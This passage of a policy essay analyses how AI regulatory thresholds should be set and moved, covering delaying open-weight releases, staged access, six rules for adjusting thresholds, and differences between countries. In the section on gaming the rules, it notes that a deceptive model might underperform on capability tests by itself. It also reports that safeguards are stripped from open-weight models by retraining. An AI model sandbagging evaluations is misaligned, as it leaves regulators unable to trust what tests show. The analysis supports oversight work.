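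The 5% estimate need not be exact, because waiting a year is better than loosening now whenever the chance of being undefended is above about 1.1%. Loosening now still has a positive expected value, and so is better than never loosening, if that chance is below 10%. At 5%, the regulator could wait four years for the answer and still do better than by loosening now, but not five.

The option value argument is strongest when the choice is all or nothing. Economists have found exceptions to it where the decision maker can choose how much to develop. Publishing a model's weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice.

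### Access that a company can withdraw

Loosening a threshold is much easier to reverse if people can use the model only through a company's service, because the company can withdraw access. Suppose the loss of 1,000 in the example built up at 100 a year, as it might with fraud. With such a service, the regulator can loosen the threshold now and have the company withdraw access after a year if the study finds society undefended. That is worth 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (10 − 100) = 90.5, slightly more than waiting. With published weights, the loss would continue for all ten years, so waiting would still be better.

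However, being able to withdraw the model doesn't help if the harm is irreversible. If an undefended capability would cause a pandemic in the first year, the whole 1,000 would be lost before anyone withdrew the model. Loosening now would then be worth only 45.5, even for a service. Withdrawing a closed model also wouldn't remove copies of its weights that thieves may have made, smaller models that competitors may have trained on its answers, or users' memory of what it told them.

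In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use the results of any trial to decide between public release and withdrawal. In their economic model, this gives the best outcome for society. A tax on expected harm does not, because the regulator can't observe developers' differing beliefs about the risks. The trial only works if its participants can't keep a copy of the AI model.

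Developers have already used staged releases, but the stages can be short. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) compares five releases and notes that OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after opening its service, which is hardly enough time to study society's defences.

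Publishing a model's weights doesn't immediately let everyone run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, more than a small hospital or a lone criminal is likely to own. But the weights will still exist when chips are cheaper or someone has made a smaller version of the model.

### Whether built-in safeguards last

Published weights would be less of a worry if a model's safeguards stayed in place after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes research on this at every stage, from choosing the training data to tracing copies after release. But so far, safeguards added after the main training have not lasted well against people determined to remove them.

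Developers often report that such safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining. According to *TamperBench* (2026), outside testers have found that the best withstand only several hundred. Developers and testers also use different attacks and measures, so it is hard to tell which safeguards work well. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports almost no guardrails in open-weight models whose refusals someone has deliberately removed.

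A more promising method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (pieces of text), more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. This result comes from the method's developers, who still call the problem "fundamentally challenging" because the risk depends partly on outsiders' resources and goals. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because a model can hardly learn to write and repair software without learning something about its flaws.

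Safeguards that an expert can remove may still be worth having. Commey points out that they can deter casual misuse by people who lack the skill or patience to remove them, although they also hinder some legitimate work. A regulator can count them as protection against crimes that many unskilled people might attempt, but as very little protection against a rare and capable attacker.

Open release also makes it harder to learn from experience. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026) relays the finding that misuse of open-weight models is harder to trace. A company may have a record of a criminal using its service, but if the criminal runs a downloaded model, investigators may never find out which model it was. The regulator may therefore not discover that loosening the threshold was a mistake.

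### When someone else will release it anyway

Waiting is less attractive if another developer publishes an equally capable model during the year. Let *q* be the probability that this happens if society turns out to be undefended. The expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000 × *q*, or 50*q*, so waiting is worth 85.5 − 50*q*. Waiting is better than loosening at once only if *q* is below 0.71.

For an ability that the leading closed models already have, *q* could easily be higher than that, because open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to ten months. A regulator with no idea of *q* should still wait. If every value of *q* were equally likely, waiting would be worth 60.5 on average, compared with 50 for not waiting. Waiting when *q* is 1 loses only 14.5, while not waiting when *q* is 0 loses 35.5.

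The value of *q* also depends on who is deciding. Suppose five developers have comparable models, and each thinks each of the others has a 27% chance of publishing. Each would then see about a 72% chance that at least one other developer publishes, and could conclude that its own restraint was pointless, even though all five would do better to wait together. This is a weakness in developers' marginal-risk clauses, which let one company's release justify another's. A government that can bind all five has to worry only about developers abroad, and an agreement between governments would lower *q* further.

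Even if someone else is certain to publish, a year's delay is worthwhile if defenders' preparations during that year cut the eventual loss from 1,000 to below 710. This is the argument for using the adaptation buffer.

Commey adds that restrictions don't delay everyone equally. A hostile state may steal a model or buy access through intermediaries, while a small software project waits for the official release. In Commey's illustrative figures, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to obtain a substitute and defenders about 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack one. Immediate release would therefore help a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers. But it would help unskilled attackers most, because hardly any of them could have found a substitute.

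Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the model's weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, giving selected defenders early access in 31%, keeping the model closed in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. When Commey widened it, the closed policy's share rose to 32%. The size of any irreversible loss is also one of the assumptions, so the comparison can't settle what to do about a capability that might cause a pandemic.

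Defenders of open release also doubt that a restriction would stay modest. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government serious about keeping a capability from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models and even access to companies' services. They want anyone who proposes such restrictions to say where they would stop. A delay with a fixed end date would partly answer this objection, but would be less effective against developers in other countries.

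### Delay can be irreversible too

A strict threshold can also cause irreversible harm. If researchers can't use a model to find a treatment, some patients may die before it arrives. If a hospital's security staff can't use the best tools, criminals may steal records that the hospital can never make private again. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model to investigate the attack on its servers after commercial models refused to help.

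*The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) makes a general case against the strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. If followed consistently, this principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Lengthy testing of new medicines, for example, protects patients from unsafe drugs but deprives other patients of drugs that would have saved them.

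Applied to AI, the strong precautionary principle would forbid a regulator both from loosening a threshold, because someone might misuse the model, and from keeping it, because someone might miss a treatment the model could have helped provide. Sunstein accepts a weaker version, in which a lack of decisive evidence is not a reason to refuse to regulate.

This criticism does not apply to option value, which takes into account the benefits lost by waiting. In the example, waiting is better as long as the first year's benefits are below 45.5. They are only 10, but they might be far higher than 45.5 if the model could help to stop an epidemic already under way, in which case the regulator should loosen the threshold at once. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, similarly argues that weak forms of precaution and of support for innovation are compatible,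 provided that regulators take into account the losses from wrongly blocking a technology.

Sunstein observes that every act is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction, and that irreversible losses may lie on all sides. For example, money spent on cutting carbon emissions can't be recovered, and neither can the greenhouse gases released by waiting. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't settle much, and the decision depends on how large and how likely each loss is. Some people would object to weighing mass deaths against lost benefits, and Sunstein takes seriously the view that some losses are different in kind. But lost benefits can include deaths too, and a patient who dies waiting for a treatment is as irreplaceable as the victim of an attack.

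A regulator may also be unable to relax a strict threshold quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action rolled the restrictions back only after years of dispute, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Commey notes that restricted access protects AI companies' subscription revenue, so they may resist loosening too.

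The value of waiting for a study is proportional to the chance that the regulator would loosen the threshold if the result were favourable. In the example, loosening now is better if that chance is below about 58%.

### When waiting achieves nothing

Fisher emphasises that the option to postpone a decision has value only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime. A regulator who waits a year, learns nothing and then loosens the threshold gets a benefit of 40 instead of 50. Repeating this every year would eventually eliminate the benefit without making anyone safer.

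If the study never flags a capability that society is defended against, it needs to identify only about 22% of the undefended ones to justify a year's delay. But someone has to carry out the study, because a year without a disaster provides very little evidence about the risk of a rare one. A regulator that only watches for incidents is therefore unlikely to learn enough to justify the wait.

Waiting can also fail because defenders are too slow. Under a policy that gives selected defenders a model first, Commey calculates the chance that they finish deploying their protections before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release:

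| Average time defenders need | Average time attackers need | Chance that defenders finish first, with a one-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 months | About 13 months | 70% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 11% |

In the second case, the attackers don't need the public release, so even an unlimited delay would raise the chance to only one in nine, which is too little to make up for slow defenders.

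Option value therefore supports a delay while someone tests or builds defences, but not an indefinite ban. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists, much as they do with nuclear material, by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and requiring safeguards. Toner takes this to mean a permanent regime, and replies that many people who talk about nonproliferation would on reflection settle for delaying open releases by a year or two.

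A permanent restriction needs a separate justification. Society must still lack defences against the capability, and the restriction must keep attackers from getting it. If the study in the example finds society undefended, loosening the threshold would lose far more than it gained, and the regulator should keep the threshold while society remains undefended. If other developers have already published the same capability, keeping the threshold no longer preserves the option, and the regulator would do better to work on defences.

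## Rules for moving a threshold

A government that expects a threshold to become outdated can set rules in advance for moving it. LawAI considers this essential because "any threshold will inevitably become obsolete". The table compares six possible rules.

| Rule | What triggers a change | Who decides | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line with scheduled review | A date in the calendar | A regulator or legislature | California (yearly advice); the EU can revise its line but has no schedule |
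| Line tied to the most advanced model | A larger training run or a better leading model | Nobody, because a formula moves the line | No, though the EU defines "high-impact capabilities" this way |
| Quick to tighten, slow to loosen | A warning sign, or evidence that defences work | A regulator | No known AI law |
| Separate lines for each danger | A review for cyber; new legislation for biology | An agency for cyber, the legislature for biology | Not in this form; the revoked US order had a separate biological line |
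| Staged access | Set conditions, or a date | Developers today; a regulator in some proposals | Only as developers' voluntary practice |
| Same line, lighter duties | Evidence about a particular model | The developer, subject to the regulator | The EU's voluntary code of practice |

Two hypothetical abilities show how the rules work. Both first appear in the same leading model, which took 10^26 FLOP to train. The browser ability is building attacks from published browser fixes, and the virus ability is guiding someone with basic laboratory training through making a contagious virus. Two years later, almost every browser installs updates within hours, so the browser ability does little harm. Vaccines, air filtration and outbreak detection are no better than before, so the virus ability is at least as dangerous as it was. By then, a good rule would have lifted the extra duties for the browser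 ability and kept them for the virus ability.

### Review on a schedule

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a compute threshold meant to track one ability will be three times too high after a year without changes. Heim and Koessler wanted American officials to check their threshold at least every couple of months. After two months, it would be only about 20% too high.

A deadline makes a review more likely. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), cites a survey in which American federal agencies were more likely to review their rules if they had a clear interval, such as "at least every X years". All the agencies surveyed said that reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time. The European Commission has no such interval for its compute threshold. According to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*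 (Bertuzzi, 2026), it has also given low priority to the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk, although designation is how it can cover dangerous models below the threshold.

A review schedule doesn't determine what the reviewer considers. A reviewer who considers only training compute and the number of developers can't tell the browser ability from the virus ability, because the same model has both. The Institute for Law & AI does include defences as a reason to change a threshold, which it says could rise or disappear "if adequate protective measures are developed".

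Some people would avoid reviews by indexing the threshold to a year, much as governments adjust payments for inflation. The law might set it at "10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency". If efficiency tripled every year, that would mean about 3.7 × 10^23 actual operations in 2026. The threshold would keep covering the same abilities without amendment, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that there is no agreed way to calculate the adjustment and that it ignores better defences. The threshold would therefore hold the browser ability indefinitely.

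### A line tied to the leader

A threshold that rises with the largest training run keeps the number of regulated models small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the American 10^26 threshold as intended to rise for this reason. A regulator with 20 specialists might reasonably want them to study the five newest models, whose abilities are hardest to predict, instead of the 200 older ones.

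Such a threshold depends on a model's training compute relative to the largest run, which can fall without the model becoming any safer. Suppose the threshold is always a tenth of the largest run, and is 10^25 FLOP when the hypothetical model appears. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, they will be ten times larger after about 20 months. The threshold will then be 10^26 FLOP, and the model will be about to drop out of scope even though it can still guide someone through making a virus.

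Newly trained models with the same abilities would fall below the threshold even sooner. If the threshold quadruples every year while the compute needed for those abilities falls to a third, the gap between them shrinks by a factor of twelve each year and closes after about 11 months. A threshold fixed at 10^25 would have covered such models for about 25 months. The formula also stops covering the browser ability a year before its defences are ready.

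The problem also arises with real models. If leading models take roughly 10^27 FLOP, as David Sacks says, the formula would put the threshold at 10^26 and exempt most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

A threshold can also follow the leading model's performance instead of its compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, but acknowledges that changes in the pace of progress would distort this definition. If the best score rises from 50 to 90 in a year, a model that scores 70 is in scope. If the best score rises only from 88 to 90, the same model is out of scope, though it is just as dangerous.

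A threshold tied to the leading AI model suits what Toner calls a "frontier target", such as knowing how fast AI is advancing, but not a fixed ability such as help with bioweapons. Toner accepts that the newest models can sometimes defend against what older ones can do, but even an excellent vaccine design protects nobody until a factory makes the doses and nurses give them.

### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

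An asymmetric rule would let a regulator lower a threshold in response to a warning sign, such as a worrying test result or a run of attacks, but raise it only on evidence that defences work. This is because a government can undo excessive caution more easily than the release of a model's weights. OpenAI followed the tightening part of this rule with Astra when it paused work because it could not rule out Critical abilities.

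American law offers a way to tighten thresholds quickly. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that Congress authorise agencies to issue interim or direct final rules, which take effect before the public has commented on them. The institute recommends this for updates in general, but Congress could allow it only for tightening, and require consultation and independently reviewed evidence before any loosening.

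False alarms are the main weakness of this approach. Suppose a false alarm tightens the threshold after three years on average, and collecting the evidence to loosen it again takes two. The threshold will then be too strict 40% of the time. If collecting the evidence took six months, the share would be 14%. A law could therefore give the regulator six months to publish a finding on whether the warning was genuine, and restore the old threshold if it wasn't.

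The rule also fails if nobody collects the evidence. A regulator that couldn't fund a study of browser updates would keep restricting the browser ability by default.

### Different lines for different dangers

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a model might come into scope by meeting either a general threshold or one for a particular danger. A legislature could keep the biological threshold fixed until it passed a new law, and let an agency review the cyber threshold every year. This suits the two hypothetical abilities, because patches reach people faster than vaccines. But the fixed biological threshold would keep restricting help with a disease that doesn't spread between people, even after hospitals had learned to treat it.

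In practice, one general-purpose model has both abilities, so the developer has to keep the virus ability from the public even after the agency stops restricting the browser ability. If the developer runs the model itself, it can try to do that with filters. If it wants to publish the weights, it has to keep the virus ability out of the model from the start, for example by filtering the training data.

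### Staged access and lighter duties

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that existing thresholds cover what developers should do as models' abilities grow, but include "little about who downstream may obtain that capability". It proposes using the same thresholds and tests to sort models into tiers of access. Developers already do something similar by choice, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

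For the browser ability, security teams might get access first, followed by customers of a closed service once 95% of browsers update within a week. Anyone might then be allowed to download the weights after testers have failed to break into updated browsers. For the virus ability, vaccine researchers might get access first, with wider release only once society could stop an outbreak from growing. The rule fails if the stages follow fixed dates, because the date for wider release may arrive before anyone has built the defences. It also fails if another developer publishes an equivalent model while the first is still at an early stage.

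A regulator can also keep the threshold where it is and require less of developers whose models cross it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends this approach, in which compute serves as the first filter and restrictions apply only where tests justify them. The EU's code of practice has a narrower version. Developers who sign it don't have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that they can skip independent external evaluation if they show the model is similarly safe to one already found to comply.

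Under lighter duties, the regulator still knows about the model and can restore the full duties if attacks increase. But comparing two models does not measure society's defences. Small differences can also add up, as they do with developers' baselines, if each new model is compared with the previous exempt one. The code would be safer if every new model were compared with one that outsiders had evaluated.

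### The two abilities under all six rules

The table shows the position two years after the invented model appeared. "Freed" means a developer can release the ability without the extra duties.

| Rule | Browser ability (society has absorbed it) | Virus ability (society has not) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed line with scheduled review | Wrongly held until a review that considers defences | Held, but wrongly freed if a review raises the whole line to reduce paperwork |
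| Line tied to the most advanced model | Freed, at first too early | Wrongly freed |
| Quick to tighten, slow to loosen | Freed if someone has produced the evidence, otherwise wrongly held | Held |
| Separate lines for each danger | Freed at the yearly cyber review | Held |
| Staged access | Freed once the conditions are met | Held, but wrongly freed if the last stage depends only on a date |
| Same line, lighter duties | Partly held, with fewer duties | Held, but with too few checks if the lighter duties apply to the whole model |

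Only the threshold tied to the leader permits the virus ability even when everyone applies the rule as written. The other rules permit it only if someone chose the wrong conditions or reviewed the wrong evidence. A legislature could also combine the rules, for example by setting separate thresholds and requiring positive evidence before anyone loosens either.

### How developers could game the rules

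The simplest way to avoid a compute threshold is to stop just below it. The Institute for Law & AI also expects companies to find "creative ways" of counting, such as splitting up a training run or outsourcing part of it, and passes on a suggestion that regulators monitor compute use below the threshold as well. If the threshold is tied to the leading model's compute, a company that trains a much larger model raises the threshold for all its other models. A firm with several models just above the threshold could therefore benefit from announcing a very large run, or from exaggerating one.

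Capability tests can be manipulated in a different way. Heim and Koessler warn that a developer could choose convenient tests or deliberately make a model underperform, and that a deceptive model might underperform on its own. If there are separate thresholds, a developer could dispute which one applies. The Institute for Law & AI notes that outsiders would struggle to verify how much biological data was used to train a model, or to say how much makes it a biological model.

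*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that even thresholds that adjust over time are wrong to target models, because future models may keep learning after release and never have a final version to measure. It favours continual safety and security procedures for the services that AI companies provide. A rule that covered the whole company would also make it pointless to split a training run between models to stay under a threshold. For now, however, LawAI prefers compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds for developers. The two approaches could be combined by using a compute threshold to identify a company and then applying its duties to everything it runs.

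### What uncertainty costs developers

Developers find it harder to plan around a threshold that can move. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains that specific rules give developers certainty but go out of date quickly, while broad principles adapt better but leave developers less sure what to do. It recommends starting with principles under close supervision and adding rules over time. It explicitly assumes that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, which is plausible for a company with a large legal department but less so for the startups that will train models with more than 10^25 FLOP as computing gets cheaper.

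*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A developer that thinks its model is harmless can argue for an exemption, but it bears the burden of proof (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). If it loses, the law treats the model as a systemic risk from the moment it met the conditions, so the developer's duties also cover the months it spent arguing.

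Governments could reduce the uncertainty by giving six months' notice before tightening a compute threshold. If efficiency tripled every year, developers could reach the same ability with about 1.7 times less compute by the end of those six months, so a regulator could set the new threshold 1.7 times lower from the start to allow for this. Notice is harder to justify if the warning sign is an attack under way. In that case, the regulator could let a training run finish and apply the new duties only to the model's release.

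### When countries move at different times

South Korea's rules for AI took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that the country's duties for "high-performance" AI, including risk management and user protection, apply to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is above the European threshold but below the Korean and American ones. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, as proposed, and Congress adopted Anthropic's proposed 10^25, the same model would be regulated in America and exempt in Europe.

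Differences between countries' rules are mostly an expense for a company with a closed model. The company can comply with each country's rules where it sells the service, or follow the strictest rules everywhere. It could also withhold the model from a strict country, whose hospitals and software firms would then lose a defensive tool. The Institute for Law & AI says developers can use computing power remotely, so data centres could move to countries with looser rules.

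Open-weight models are different because people everywhere can download them. If four countries forbid publishing a model with the virus ability and a fifth allows it, anyone in the four can get it from the fifth. The loosest country with a capable developer therefore sets the effective threshold for all five, and another government achieves little by tightening its own threshold until that country tightens too.

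Countries' defences also differ. In the earlier browser example, 97% of a country's 40 million browsers updated within a week, and annual losses were £6 million. In a country of the same size where 60% updated in that time, annual losses would be £80 million under the same assumptions. The better-defended country could reasonably loosen its threshold based on its own evidence, but most of the harm from a published model would fall on the other country.

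Governments may also loosen thresholds because they fear losing a race. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that weaker risk thresholds can damage the security they are meant to protect, because adversaries can exploit flaws in AI models built into critical infrastructure. A government that wanted to loosen its thresholds before its neighbours did could start with closed services for domestic users, and wait for evidence about other countries' defences before allowing anyone to publish model weights.
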